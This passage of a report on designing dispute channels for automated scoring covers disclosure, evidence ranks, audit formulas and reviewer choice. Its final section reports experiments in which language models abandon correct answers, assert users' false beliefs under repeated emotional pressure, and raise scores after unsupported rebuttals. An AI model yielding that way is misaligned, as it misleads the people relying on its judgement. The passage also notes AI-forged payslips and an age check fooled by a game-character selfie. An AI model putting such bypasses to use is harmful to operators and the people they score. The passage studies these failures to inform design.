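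Strictness can also persist after it has stopped being useful. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) simulates banks and applicants that adjust to one another over many rounds. The banks tended to become strict, which harmed good applicants. Better detection of faking reduced this harm, and advising rejected applicants could steer them towards real improvement. Retraining the scoring model faster sometimes made things worse, because the system settled into a state where unqualified applicants kept cheating.

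The same three researchers found in *Population size effects on strategic classification dynamics* (2026) that applicants tend to do worse when there are few banks, and that some of the harm remains even if the banks catch every fake. The payoffs in their model explain why. If all good applicants overprepare, a strict bank loses none of them and has no reason to relax, and as long as every bank is strict, good applicants have to keep overpreparing.

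### Reasons, facts and the formula

Telling people more about their scores makes both honest corrections and fake ones easier, so how much to tell them depends on how much easier it makes each. In Aisha's case, the bank recorded her debt payments as 48% of her income when the right figure was 45% and the limit was 40%.

The bank could tell her only its verdict and the reason, which is that her debts are too high relative to her income. She then knows why the bank decided as it did but can't tell whether it has the right figures. Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that much of the work on algorithmic accountability goes no further than this kind of explanation. A person who hears that her risk score was 0.73 may understand why she lost, but she can't check the score or produce evidence against it. Reasons are more useful when the dispute is about judgement. The vegan with thalassaemia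 has to know that his diet raised his score before he can explain why it shouldn't have.

The bank could also show Aisha the facts it holds, which are monthly debt payments of \$2,400 and a monthly income of \$5,000. She would see at once that the first figure is wrong, because her payments are \$2,250. Without the record, she might spend weeks guessing what the mistake was. A forger would gain much less from seeing his record, because it is correct and he already knows what it contains.

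He does learn which facts the bank looks at, and knowing that can be enough to change people's answers. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a study in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport owning one by 16% in a later survey, to look poorer. Credit washers use their reports to find debts to disown. But the reports would help them little without the four-day block, which removes a debt before anyone has checked the claim. Hiding credit reports would barely hinder them, and it would leave people like Dora unable to find the errors in theirs.

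Finally, the bank could reveal the formula, which in this case is the 40% limit. Aisha now knows that correcting her record won't get her the mortgage, so she can skip the dispute and work on getting her payments down to \$2,000 a month. A forger who also pays \$2,250 a month learns that he needs to show an income of at least \$5,625. This is of little use to him if his employer or the tax office reports his income directly to the bank, but very useful if he is self-employed and writes his own accounts.

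### What publishing the formula costs

Björkegren and colleagues measured the downside of publishing a formula in an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. They built a smartphone app that recorded how people used their phones, like those lenders in many developing countries use to set credit limits. Phone use predicts some things about a person, such as income, but it is easy to change, and Kenyan borrowers had already learned which habits raised their limits.

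The researchers first measured how hard each habit was to fake. Each week they paid randomly chosen participants to change one habit, such as making more calls or receiving fewer texts. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, and texts were easier to change than calls. Simple measures, such as the average length of a call, were easier to manipulate than complicated ones, such as how much call length varied.

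Researchers offered people up to 1,000 shillings (about \$10) if an app guessed that they were, for example, high earners. They randomly varied how much participants knew about the app's formula. When participants knew the formula, standard models' predictions got worse by 23% on average, compared with about 8% for a model that accounted for manipulation.

The better model gives less weight to habits that are easy to fake. In the researchers' simplest version, people change a habit in proportion to its weight in the score divided by the difficulty of changing it. Doubling the weight of outgoing texts therefore doubles the number of extra texts people send. The model is somewhat less accurate on honest data because it relies less on some of the best predictors, but it loses much less accuracy once people change their habits in response.

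The 8% is encouraging, but it comes from a game in which the researchers invited people to fool the app for a small prize. A loan or a disability benefit is worth far more, which gives people a reason to try harder and to buy help. But participants broke no law by changing their phone habits, whereas someone who forges a document for a bank risks prosecution.

Colombia's government used a poverty score to decide which households qualified for social programmes, and at one point it gave local officials the formula. Camacho and Conover (2011) found that many more households than expected then scored just inside the cut-off for eligibility. According to Björkegren and colleagues, the manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget. Camacho and Conover also heard stories of families hiding their assets, or "borrowing and lending children", to look poorer.

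In the Colombian case, the formula went to officials, who could influence the data and had political reasons to please voters, so the case doesn't show that it is dangerous to tell poor families how the government scores them. An operator that worries about leaks should therefore look at its own staff and contractors as well as the people it scores. The cases also suggest that an operator can reveal the weights of facts that it checks against an independent source, such as debts that lenders report, while withholding the weights of facts that people report about themselves. An auditor should still see the whole formula, because otherwise a fault like robo-debt's could go unnoticed for years.

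### What secrecy costs

Many operators keep the whole formula secret and retrain their models when people start to game them. Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy "is not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. In Germany, volunteers donated their data to a project that tried to reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau.

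An operator can make more errors when people have partial knowledge of its scoring rule than when they know the rule fully. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies an operator that allows for gaming when it sets its rule but keeps the rule secret, so people guess it from what happened to their friends. The researchers call the resulting increase in the operator's errors the price of opacity.

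The earlier example shows how a small misunderstanding can cause many errors. The operator set its cut-off at 70 because it expected people at 60 to 69 to raise their scores to meet it. Suppose it keeps the cut-off secret and everyone believes it is 69. The people at 60 to 68 pay to reach 69, the person already there does nothing, and the operator wrongly rejects all ten. If everyone believed the cut-off was 71, the operator would wrongly reject only the person at 60, but the others would pay for a point they didn't need.

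Ghalme and colleagues tested this on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American website where people lend to one another. Their data included a social network of the site's users, so they could simulate what each person would learn from friends. When people had seen only a few decisions, the operator's rule was about nine percentage points less accurate if kept secret than if published. The gap was still about four points when each person had seen 4,096 decisions. When people had little information, the rule rejected about half of the qualified people it would have accepted if they had known the rule.

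Secrecy also did the most harm to people with few connections. One simulated user would have got a loan if she had reported the truth. But the site had turned down nearly all of her friends, so she thought she needed to change her application, and the change got it rejected.

These figures are limited because the researchers simulated people's responses and treated Prosper's own risk ratings as the truth instead of checking who repaid. They also compared secrecy with publication only for a rule that already allows for gaming. If nobody guesses anything or responds, an operator can do very well with a simple secret rule. In the example, a secret cut-off of 60 would then make no mistakes. But secrecy has to be nearly complete to work this way, and it gets harder to maintain as more people receive decisions and compare them.

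Retraining doesn't solve the problem quickly either. Björkegren and colleagues simulated an operator that announces a formula, watches people respond, estimates a new formula from all the data so far, and repeats the process. The operator needed more than a thousand rounds to get close to the result their method reached at once. They chose the simulation to show how standard methods can fail, so it isn't a typical case. But even a dozen rounds would take too long for a lender that has to wait months to learn whether a borrower repays.

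### Advice without the formula

An operator can also tell rejected people what to change without explaining the scoring formula. This advice, called recourse, helps people who want to improve, and the operator benefits when they do. A bank, for example, earns money from borrowers who repay, so it seems to have a reason to offer recourse.

Chen, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *To Give or Not to Give?*, show why a bank may prefer not to tell rejected applicants how to get approved. Advice such as "pay off \$3,000 and you will be approved" describes an application that only just passes. People share such advice online, and other applicants can copy the approved profile without paying off anything. In the paper's model, the bank gains 1 for every loan that is repaid and loses 1 for every default. It often does best by withholding advice from many people, or even from almost everyone. Some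 rejected applicants then have no honest way to succeed, so they give up or cheat.

The researchers tested the model on three datasets covering law students, incomes and German credit, assuming that people shared successful profiles 70% of the time. As the bank advised more people, a smaller share of rejected applicants improved and a larger share cheated. But withholding advice made it harder for rejected applicants to succeed, often especially for those in disadvantaged groups.

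Subsidies can make honest improvement cheaper than faking it. Suppose an applicant with a score of 55 learns that the cut-off is 60, and that reaching it honestly would cost 8 units while faking it would cost 5. The applicant fakes it. If a government programme pays half the cost of improving, perhaps through a free course on managing debt, the honest route costs only 4 units. In the tests, almost everyone improved when the subsidy covered nearly the whole cost. Small subsidies sometimes widened the gap between groups, because only people who could already improve cheaply used them.

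This seems to contradict the finding by Hu and colleagues that subsidies can hurt everyone but the operator. But the subsidy in their model makes it cheaper to look qualified, while Chen and colleagues subsidise becoming qualified. Chen and colleagues also hold the cut-off fixed. A bank that raised its cut-off as more people improved could take back some of the benefit, so anyone who pays for such a programme should watch whether the cut-off rises afterwards.

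Harris, Chen and colleagues are more optimistic about advice in *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse*. They describe a bank that announces, before it trains its model, how it will turn the finished model into recommendations. The bank then tells each applicant what to do but not how the model works. It designs the recommendations so that applicants who don't know how the model works expect to gain by following them. On average, the bank does at least as well as it would under full secrecy or full disclosure, and sometimes much better. Applicants do no worse on average than if the bank told them nothing, but they may do worse than if they knew how the model works, because the bank can sometimes recommend a burdensome step that makes no difference to its decision.

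This result depends on applicants not learning from one another, but in the model by Chen and colleagues, that learning causes the problem. Which model fits better depends on the advice. A bank can safely tell an applicant to pay off a particular loan, because the lender will confirm whether they have. Telling an applicant to list more work experience invites copying, unless the employer confirms it. A bank could therefore advise everyone on things it can verify and be more careful with the rest.

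### Letting people test a decision

Advice tells people how to satisfy a rule, but someone who thinks the decision was wrong needs evidence against it. Stewart collected 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025 in which people or regulators challenged automated decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and benefits. In the 120 cases that had ended, challengers won 101 of the 109 (93%) in which they got some access to evidence about the system, and 1 of the 11 (9%) in which they got none.

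The US agency that enforces employment discrimination law could compare how the hiring software of iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, treated applicants of different ages. It found that the software filtered out older applicants, and the company settled for \$365,000 in 2023. Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, however, couldn't check the risk score that a program called COMPAS had given him. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court called the secrecy a significant problem but allowed the score to be used.

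The gap between 93% and 9% almost certainly exaggerates the effect of access, as Stewart acknowledges. Lawyers and regulators choose strong cases, and strong cases are more likely to get as far as disclosure. In borderline cases, Stewart also counted challengers as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system. People with a good case are more likely to be able to do that, so the measure of access partly reflects how good the case was. Stewart did all the coding alone, and 17 of the 28 cases without access were still running. With only 11 finished cases, the true success rate without access could be as high as about 40%.

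Access also doesn't help if the law gives the challenger no claim. All six cases against online platforms failed despite full access, because Section 230, a US law, shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

Even if the size of the effect is uncertain, Loomis probably could not have shown that his score was wrong without a way to check it. Stewart suggests letting people rerun a decision with changed inputs and see whether the outcome changes, without seeing inside the model. Aisha could ask whether 45% would have been enough, learn that it wouldn't, and save herself and the bank a dispute.

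Unlimited testing would reveal the cut-off, though. On a 100-point scale, a person can find it with seven yes-or-no tests by halving the remaining range each time. Limiting everyone to one test wouldn't prevent this, because seven applicants could pool their results. For high-risk decisions, Stewart proposes that licensed representatives run the tests. A bank could also test only the figures that an applicant has documented, as Aisha could document her 45%. Applicants then couldn't choose which values to test, so even a large group would take much longer to find the cut-off.

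## Deciding what evidence to accept and how to check it

Aisha can tell the bank that her debt payments are \$2,250 a month, send a loan statement that shows it, or let the bank ask the lender. Lying is much easier the first way than the last. An operator has to decide which kind of evidence is enough to change a score and how often to check it.

### Four ranks of evidence

| Evidence | Example | What a liar has to do | What it costs an honest person |
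|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own statement | "I earn \$4,000 a month" | Write it | Almost nothing |
| A document the person supplies | A payslip | Forge or alter one | Finding it and sending it |
| A record from an independent source | The employer confirms the pay | Get the source to lie, or profit from its mistake | Waiting, and agreeing to the check |
| A fresh test | A student answers questions about a disputed essay | Prepare answers, or send somebody else | Time, travel and nerves |

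The table ranks evidence from easiest to hardest to fake, but the order has exceptions. In Rebecca Sheppard's dispute over her ex-husband's loan, the account manager's letter contradicted what the bureaus said they had verified. If the letter was genuine, the confirmation was wrong. A lender isn't an independent source in a dispute about its own records, so the reviewer should look for someone with no stake in the answer.

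New tests work only if the disputed thing still exists. A professor can question a student about an essay months later, but an insurer can't rerun a car accident to check a claim.

### Cheap forgeries

Making a convincing fake payslip used to take some skill with image-editing software, or the money to hire someone who had it. In 2025, general-purpose AI models became able to draw one from a short description. AppZen, an expense-software company that sells tools for detecting such fakes, told the Financial Times that AI-made receipts accounted for about 14% of the fraudulent documents submitted in September 2025, up from none a year earlier. The figure shows that people were using AI forgeries to claim money within months of the tools appearing, but not that fraud as a whole grew, since some forgers may only have changed tools.

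A reviewer now learns much less from looking at a document than from asking whoever issued it. A payslip is still useful because it names an employer the reviewer can contact and gives a figure the employer can confirm.

Fresh tests can fail in a similar way. In 2025 some British users of the chat platform Discord passed its facial age check with a realistic selfie of a video-game character. Discord and its age-check supplier, k-ID, then worked to fix the flaw. The test was weak because users took it alone with their own cameras, so a designer who relies on a fresh test has to control the conditions under which people take it.

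### What a reviewer can learn from silence

Economists call evidence hard if only people telling the truth can produce it. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) describes the standard model, in which people cannot lie but may withhold information.

Suppose three freelancers earn \$30,000, \$40,000 and \$50,000, and each has a tax record that nobody can forge. If all three stayed silent, a bank would guess that each earns the average, \$40,000. The freelancer who earns \$50,000 therefore shows the record. The bank now expects the silent applicants to average \$35,000, so the one who earns \$40,000 shows a record too, and the bank can infer that the last earns \$30,000. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) traces this argument to separate 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom. The argument suggests that an operator could learn the truth about everybody by accepting hard evidence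 and assuming the worst about anyone who offers none.

The argument fails when some people have no evidence and can't prove that they have none, a case that Dye modelled in 1985. Suppose a university accuses 100 students of using AI, and half of them did. A document's version history would clear the honest students and expose the cheats, but 30 students, 15 from each group, wrote on a computer that kept no history. The 35 honest students who have a history send it in, and the other 65 students, 15 of them honest, stay silent. If the university treats silence as guilt, it punishes those 15 honest students, and if it treats silence as innocence, it clears all 50 cheats.

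Silence is also ambiguous when everyone has evidence but showing it burdens some people more than others. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) unifies several models of withheld evidence by assuming that each person faces a burden of disclosure that only they know. For example, a student whose version history also contains notes about an illness may accept a zero rather than show it.

The university could require its students to write in software that keeps a history. If only 2 of the 100 accused students lacked a history, only one of the 51 students who stayed silent would be honest. That student would still need another way to prove their innocence, such as an oral exam.

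If people can choose between forms of evidence, they can submit the one that favors them. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of US college applicants, who can submit scores from either of two admission tests, the SAT and the ACT. Someone who took both can hide the worse score, and the college can't tell them from someone who took only one. If it admits people who show only a high ACT score, it also admits everyone who did well on the ACT and badly on the SAT. The most accurate rule in this example rejects applicants who took only the ACT and did well, although the college would like to admit them.

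Krishnaswamy and colleagues prove that every rule that gives nobody a reason to hide anything consists of one or more routes, each with a fixed list of required items. An applicant who lacks an item fails that route, and gets the best result among the routes they can complete. For a dispute over income, the operator could accept either the last three payslips or last year's tax return. Sending extra documents then never hurts anyone, so nobody gains by holding one back. Requiring results from two AI detectors that the university names in advance is one such route.

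The list should also set the dates that the evidence must cover. In Jiang's main example, a hedge fund can hide the early part of its trading record because investors don't know when the record began. Similarly, a self-employed borrower can send bank statements from only the best three months of the year.

### How often to audit

If people can fake the evidence, the operator can accept documents and audit a random share of them with the issuer. Suppose a false claim is worth $G$ to the person who makes it, and faking the evidence costs $c$. The operator audits a share $q$ of claims, and an audit exposes a fake with probability $d$. Anyone it exposes loses the gain and pays a penalty $F$. Since the chance of exposure is $qd$, a faker's average profit is

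$$(1-qd)\,G - qd\,F - c = (G-c) - qd\,(G+F).$$

The profit falls to zero when

$$q = \frac{G-c}{d\,(G+F)}.$$

The top of the fraction is what a successful faker earns. The bottom is what exposure costs, multiplied by the chance that an audit leads to it. For a claim worth \$1,000 and a forgery that costs \$50, the formula gives these audit rates:

| Penalty | Rate needed if audits expose 80% of fakes | Rate needed if audits expose 40% |
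|---|---|---|
| \$0 | No rate is enough | No rate is enough |
| \$1,000 | 59% | No rate is enough |
| \$4,000 | 24% | 48% |

The first row describes an operator that rejects false claims without penalizing them. Even if it audits everyone and exposes 80% of the fakes, a faker still makes \$150 on average, because one fake in five succeeds and the others cost only \$50 each.

Lowering the cost of forgery, $c$, does little damage. Even if forgery became free, the detection rate needed at a \$1,000 penalty would rise only from 59% to 62.5%. Better forgeries are a greater danger because they lower the actual detection rate, $d$. An auditor who only inspects the document may go from exposing 80% of fakes to exposing 40%, too few for a \$1,000 penalty to deter anybody. Phoning the employer would still expose as many fakes as before.

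Free forgeries also make small frauds worthwhile. Nobody would spend \$50 to fake a \$40 expense receipt, but many people might if faking it were free. With a \$1,000 penalty, auditing one in 20 such claims is enough to deter them.

The formula assumes that people know the audit rate and believe it. Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017) show in *Evidence Games* that when people can withhold evidence but not fake it, a reviewer who decides after seeing the evidence can, under natural conditions, do as well as one who commits to a rule in advance. Commitment matters for audits, however, because once they work they find only honest claims, and a manager looking for savings will be tempted to stop them. People will then have a reason to cheat again. An operator can make its promise to audit credible by publishing how many claims it audited and what it found.

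### Honest people who fail an audit

Audits make mistakes too. An employer's clerk may look up the wrong Ana, or the employer may have closed. Let $b$ be the chance that an audit wrongly finds an honest claim false. An honest person then loses $qb(G+F)$ on average. If the operator audits just enough to deter fakes, this becomes

$$q\,b\,(G+F) = \frac{b\,(G-c)}{d}.$$

The size of the penalty doesn't change the average loss to an honest claimant, which is about \$59 if $b$ is 5% and $d$ is 80%. A higher penalty lets the operator audit fewer people and so wrongly punish fewer, but each person wrongly punished loses more. With a \$1,000 penalty, about 30 of every 1,000 honest claimants lose \$2,000 each, counting the claim itself. With a \$4,000 penalty, 12 lose \$5,000 each. With a \$99,000 penalty, fewer than one loses \$100,000.

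The largest penalty would let the operator spend the least on audits, but losing \$100,000 is much more than 50 times as bad as losing \$2,000, because it can leave a family without a home. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models audits in which the harm to a wrongly accused person grows faster than the penalty. In this model, the best penalty for society doesn't depend on how much a cheat stands to gain, so when more is at stake, the operator should audit more often instead of punishing more harshly. An operator that doesn't bear the harm will prefer the harshest penalty the law allows and very few audits, so somebody else should cap the penalty.

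Raising a penalty beyond what someone can pay also adds no deterrence. A \$4,000 fine deters someone with only \$1,000 to lose no more than a \$1,000 fine would, so an operator would have to audit 59% of claims to deter them, not 24%. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that an operator with a single audit rate usually does best by leaving such people undeterred, since catching the last few cheats costs more than it saves. Some remaining fraud therefore doesn't mean the audits have failed.

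Auditing more people than the formula requires also does harm. With a \$4,000 penalty, auditing all claimants instead of 24% of them would deter no one else, but would wrongly punish 50 of every 1,000 honest claimants instead of 12.

It is better to reduce mistakes by penalising people only when auditors have positive proof of a fake, such as an employer's statement that it never issued the payslip, and asking for another document when they merely can't confirm the claim. This might lower $d$ from 80% to 60% and $b$ from 5% to 1%. At a \$4,000 penalty, the operator would have to audit 32% of claims instead of 24%, but it would wrongly punish only 3 in 1,000 honest claimants.

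Ebrahimi and Franceschetti leave out appeals against the audit itself, which real dispute channels would need. They also assume that the chance of detection doesn't depend on the size of the lie, and they test the model only in simulations.

### Whom to audit

Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, prove that auditing the claims that look most suspicious is often a mistake. They model an agency that knows some facts about each household and relies on the household to report others, such as a history of drug use. The agency publishes its scoring rule and audit policy, and gives help to everyone who scores above a cut-off. Households caught lying lose the help and pay a fine.

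The best policy is to choose whom to check at random, with equal chances, from everyone above the cut-off who could have got there by lying. If the agency checked one kind of story less often than another, liars would switch to that story. It needn't check people who would have qualified whatever they said about themselves, and it should always check a report that can't be true. With no audits at all, the only rule that gives nobody a reason to lie is one that ignores everything people report about themselves.

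For a dispute channel, this suggests auditing a random sample of the disputes that would change the outcome if accepted. Aisha's correction wouldn't get her the mortgage, so the bank has little reason to audit it. The bank may want to check it later, if she applies again and the corrected figure could change the decision.

The problem is harder when the agency can help only a fixed number of people, such as when it gives 100 flats to the 100 households with the highest scores. Finding the best policy is then computationally intractable in general, because when the agency rejects one liar, somebody else moves up. Auditing the winners at random still works if there are enough audits. If the fine equals the value of a flat, auditing 50 of the 100 winners is enough to keep everybody honest, and if the fine is four times that value, 20 audits are enough. The formula above gives the same figures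 if faking is free and audits never fail.

Estornell and colleagues assume that audits never make mistakes and that the agency knows how the true facts vary across the population. They also give the agency a fixed number of audits, which is risky for a dispute channel. An operator that can carry out 300 audits and receives 500 disputes that matter can audit 60% of them, which is just enough to deter forgeries with a \$1,000 penalty. If an AI filing tool raises the number of disputes to 5,000, the audit rate falls to 6%, and deterring the same forgeries would take a penalty of nearly \$19,000. An operator that expects surges should promise to audit a fixed share of disputes instead of a fixed number, and budget for it.

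### Making the honest route cheaper

So far, somebody who doesn't fake a claim gets nothing. Carl, who forged a payslip, might instead earn more, as Ben did. In the model by Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, a person compares faking with the cheapest honest way to qualify. If that costs $R$, and $R$ is less than $G$, then $R$ replaces $G$ in the top of the fraction:

$$q = \frac{R-c}{d\,(G+F)}.$$

If Carl could qualify honestly for \$600, the audit rate needed with a \$1,000 penalty would fall from 59% to 34%. Auditing 69% of claims would be enough even without a penalty, because a faker who is caught loses a gain they could have earned honestly for \$600.

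Ebrahimi and Franceschetti conclude that one institution may see cheating and another honest effort, even if both use the same scoring rule and people face the same costs, because the institutions treat people who are caught differently. Audits also let an operator keep using a useful fact that is easy to fake, which it would have to discard in models without audits.

Estornell, Chen and colleagues, in *Incentivizing Recourse through Auditing in Strategic Classification* (2023), study how a bank should audit when applicants can either lie or improve. Auditing all approved applicants at the same rate is best both for a bank that cares only about profit and for one that wants as many people as possible to improve. The bank doesn't need to know what improvement costs.

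The bank could also spend part of its audit budget on lowering the cost of improving, for example through lessons on managing money. This is worthwhile if the cost falls by a larger proportion than the audit budget does. For instance, spending 10% of the budget has to lower the cost by more than 10%. In one of the paper's examples, the bank does best by spending nearly half of the budget this way. However, when approval is worth more to some applicants than to others, the bank's interests can differ from those of people who want applicants to improve.

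Weak audits can be worse for applicants than strong ones. When Estornell, Chen and colleagues simulated applicants' choices using four datasets on incomes, law students and loans, total fines were highest at intermediate audit levels. The example above shows why. With a \$1,000 penalty and a 50% audit rate, applicants still gain by faking on average, so all 1,000 would-be fakers do it and the operator fines 400 of them a total of \$400,000. At a 60% audit rate, nobody fakes, so nobody is fined. An operator that can't afford to deter cheating should therefore be wary of audits that mainly collect fines.

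The simulations take the audits to be error-free, so none of those fines falls on an honest person.

### What proof costs honest people

Stricter evidence rules keep out fakes, but they also keep out people whose claims are true but who lack the documents to prove them. In the earlier example of 100,000 rejections, of which 5,000 were wrong, the channel corrected 1,200 errors and added 190. Suppose the operator starts to require a record from an independent source. A quarter of the honest people who would have won can't get one, and the requirement prevents nine in ten of the mistaken reversals. The channel now corrects 900 errors and adds 19, so the stricter rule raises the total number of errors from 3,990 to 4,119.

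When filing was easy and people had coaching, the channel added 5,700 errors, for a total of 9,500. The same rule would cut that total to 4,670. Demanding strong evidence from everyone is worthwhile only where fakes are common. Elsewhere, the operator can accept a document from everyone and check a random quarter or so of the documents with the independent source. This also moves the work of getting confirmation from the claimant to the operator.

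People without documents need another way to support their claim, but cheats can use each additional route too. Since September 2026, Discord has given adults it doesn't automatically recognise several ways to prove their age (Washenko, 2026, *Discord rolls out its revised age verification policy*). Its help page lists seven, including a credit card, a video selfie, a scan of an identity document and an age range from Apple's or Google's app store, though not every user gets all seven. An adult without a passport can use a card, but a teenager may know a parent's card number. If each of five methods wrongly passes one 16-year-old in 20, independently of the others, a 16-year-old who tries all five has a 23% chance of getting through. Discord reduces this risk by limiting retries and sometimes asking for a second method. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find the same difficulty in their model, where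 audits deter a person only if they cover every fake that person would gain from. The alternative route should therefore be about as hard to fake as the main one, even if it requires quite different evidence.

The proof people submit can also leak. In October 2025 Discord disclosed that an intruder had reached its customer-support data through a contractor, 5CA. According to Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025), the breach may have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs. The contractor had used the photos to review appeals about age.

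Proton, a company that sells privacy software, reported that the hackers claimed to have more than 2.1 million ID photos. Discord told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that the numbers in circulation were wrong and part of an extortion attempt. 5CA denied that it had handled IDs for Discord or that its systems had been hacked, though it allowed for human error. Discord's figure of 70,000 users is better supported, since Discord contacted the people affected and the hackers wanted money. But Discord had reasons to keep its figure low, and the hackers were counting photos, not users.

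The people whose IDs were exposed had submitted them so that Discord would review their age. Anyone who accepted a wrong age estimate had no ID in the system to expose. A person who knows this may reasonably decide not to file, and the operator never learns that an honest dispute was lost.

In *Getting Global Age Assurance Right*, a February 2026 post, Discord announced that it had dropped the contractor and would accept facial age estimates only from suppliers whose software runs entirely on the user's device. Discord says its suppliers now delete documents once they have confirmed the age group, and pass on only the result. Other operators could copy this. For example, a bank that needs to know whether Aisha's payments exceed \$2,000 a month can ask her lender for a yes or no, without ever holding the statement.

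Deleting documents immediately makes later audits impossible, and a rejected claimant may need to show what they sent. To address both problems, an operator can choose which claims to audit on the day the claims arrive, finish those audits before deleting any documents, and give the claimant a dated receipt that lists the documents and the result.

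## Choosing who or what reviews a disputed assessment

Suppose an AI system gives an essay 58 points when the pass mark is 60, and the student disputes the score. The university can ask the same model to look again, send the essay to a different model, or give it to a lecturer, who may or may not see the 58 first. This choice largely determines how often the reviewer overturns wrong assessments ($s$ in the accuracy condition) and right ones ($f$).

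| Reviewer | What it can correct | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, asked again | An unlucky score | Repeats its consistent mistakes and may give way to pressure |
| A separate model | Mistakes peculiar to the first model | May be stricter or more lenient than the first |
| A human who sees the first score | Mistakes that are easy to check | Tends to agree with the score |
| A human who doesn't see it | Mistakes that models share | Takes longer, and humans disagree with one another |

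Outside dispute bodies, like those that hear content-moderation appeals, face the same choice.

### Arguing with the model that gave the score

The easiest kind of review to provide is to have the model reconsider in the same conversation after the student types an objection. Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested how eight language models respond to such objections in *Challenging the Evaluator*. They selected multiple-choice questions that two models answered differently, on subjects such as medicine, logic and everyday knowledge, and presented one model's answer to the other as an objection. The tested model's first answer was right in about half of the cases, so changing it was sometimes a correction and sometimes a mistake.

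In one version, side-by-side judging, the researchers showed the model the question and both answers together, outside any conversation, and asked it to choose the better one. In the other versions, the objection came as a user's reply.

| How the objection reached the model | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers dropped | Net correction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side with the original answer | 56% | 31% | 24.6 |
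| A reply with full reasoning | 66% | 45% | 21.1 |
| A reply saying only "The answer should be C" | 93% | 76% | 17.1 |
| A neutral request to assess answer C, without reasoning | 32% | 16% | 15.2 |

The last two rows contain the same information, and neither gives an argument. Models dropped right answers more than four times as often when the proposed answer was stated as a correction as when they were asked to assess it. When there was an argument, its quality did matter. In 319 cases with full reasoning, another model rated both arguments out of 25. On average, the objection scored 0.9 points higher than the original argument when the model under test switched answers, and 2.6 points lower when it didn't.

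Side-by-side judging had the best net correction, but that figure depends on half of the original answers being wrong. With these rates, side-by-side judging reduces errors only if more than 36% of the disputed assessments are wrong, and replying "The answer should be C" reduces them only if more than 45% are wrong. In the first example of the accuracy condition, only 28% of the disputes came from wrongly rejected people, so side-by-side judging would have raised the total from 5,000 errors to about 5,300, and that reply would have raised it to about 6,500.

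A question with one right answer is different from an essay or a loan application. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Llama 4, are also old now.

### Newer models under repeated pressure

Newer models still give way when somebody keeps pushing. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, simulated a user who sincerely believes something false and answers every correction with a new one-sentence argument. They counted a model as having collapsed only when it asserted the false belief itself, without conditions. On 100 questions with a false premise, four commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, collapsed in 25% to 51% of conversations within five turns and in 65% to 97% within 25. (In 2% to 8% of the conversations, the model was wrong from the start.)

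Emotional appeals worked best, weakening the model's position in 44% of the turns that used them, compared with 20% for faulty logical arguments. Three of the commercial models showed their reasoning, which still contained the correct fact in 50% to 83% of their collapses on these questions. So a more knowledgeable model would not necessarily be a firmer reviewer.

Telling a model to put accuracy first makes it much less likely to give way to pressure. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in more natural conversations with five user messages. On average, the models gave way to pressure without new reasons in 33% of 390 scenarios. With the instruction, the figure fell to 5%. The models always changed their minds when new evidence justified it, with or without the instruction. But the instruction made them colder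 and more likely to ignore what users had told them about their feelings. That is acceptable in a dispute channel, because somebody else can write the letter to the scored person.

Both experiments used everyday conversations. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a real dispute in *When AI reviews science*. They had GPT 5.1 and Gemini 2.5 score 100 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, then sent each model a confident reply that disputed its criticisms but offered no evidence. Scores rose by an average of 0.53 points on a ten-point scale, and none fell. The share of papers whose scores rose is 81% in the text but 89% in a figure caption.

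Human reviewers at the same conference changed their scores less, even though real authors can add explanations and results. According to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), 75% to 81% of the scores at ICLR in 2024 and 2025 stayed the same after the authors replied, and 17% to 23% rose. Human reviewers may be too stubborn, but the AI reviewers changed their scores after replies that gave them no reason to.

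An operator can avoid most of this pressure by not letting people converse with the reviewer. The scored person sends one written objection, and the reviewer considers it in a fresh session, with no earlier answer to defend or abandon.

### Trying again until the score is high enough

A person can also get a better score from the same model by luck. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one model may give the same essay 57 points today and 61 tomorrow. Suppose that repeated scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points, and that Emil's essay would average 58 over many runs. With a pass mark of 60, he passes if luck adds at least 2 points, which happens 31% of the time. If he can try three times and keep the best score, his chance is

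$$1-(1-0.31)^3 \approx 67\%.$$

Farah's essay would average 62, so she deserves to pass, but with a single score she fails 31% of the time. A good rule for combining scores helps Farah much more than Emil. In the table, both dispute only if they fail.

| Rule | Emil passes | Farah passes |
|---|---|---|
| First score only | 31% | 69% |
| Highest of up to three scores | 67% | 97% |
| Latest score, with up to three tries | 67% | 97% |
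| One binding second score | 52% | 90% |
| Average of the first score and a second | 38% | 83% |
| Average of nine new scores, binding | 35% | 98% |

Counting the latest score gives the same result as counting the highest, unless everyone has to take all three tries. A lower score doesn't hurt someone who has already failed, and people stop trying once they pass.

A single binding second score raises Emil's and Farah's chances by 21 points each. If equal numbers of people are in Emil's and Farah's positions, the review creates as many errors as it corrects. Averaging the first two scores does better because it raises Farah's chance by 14 points and Emil's by only 7.

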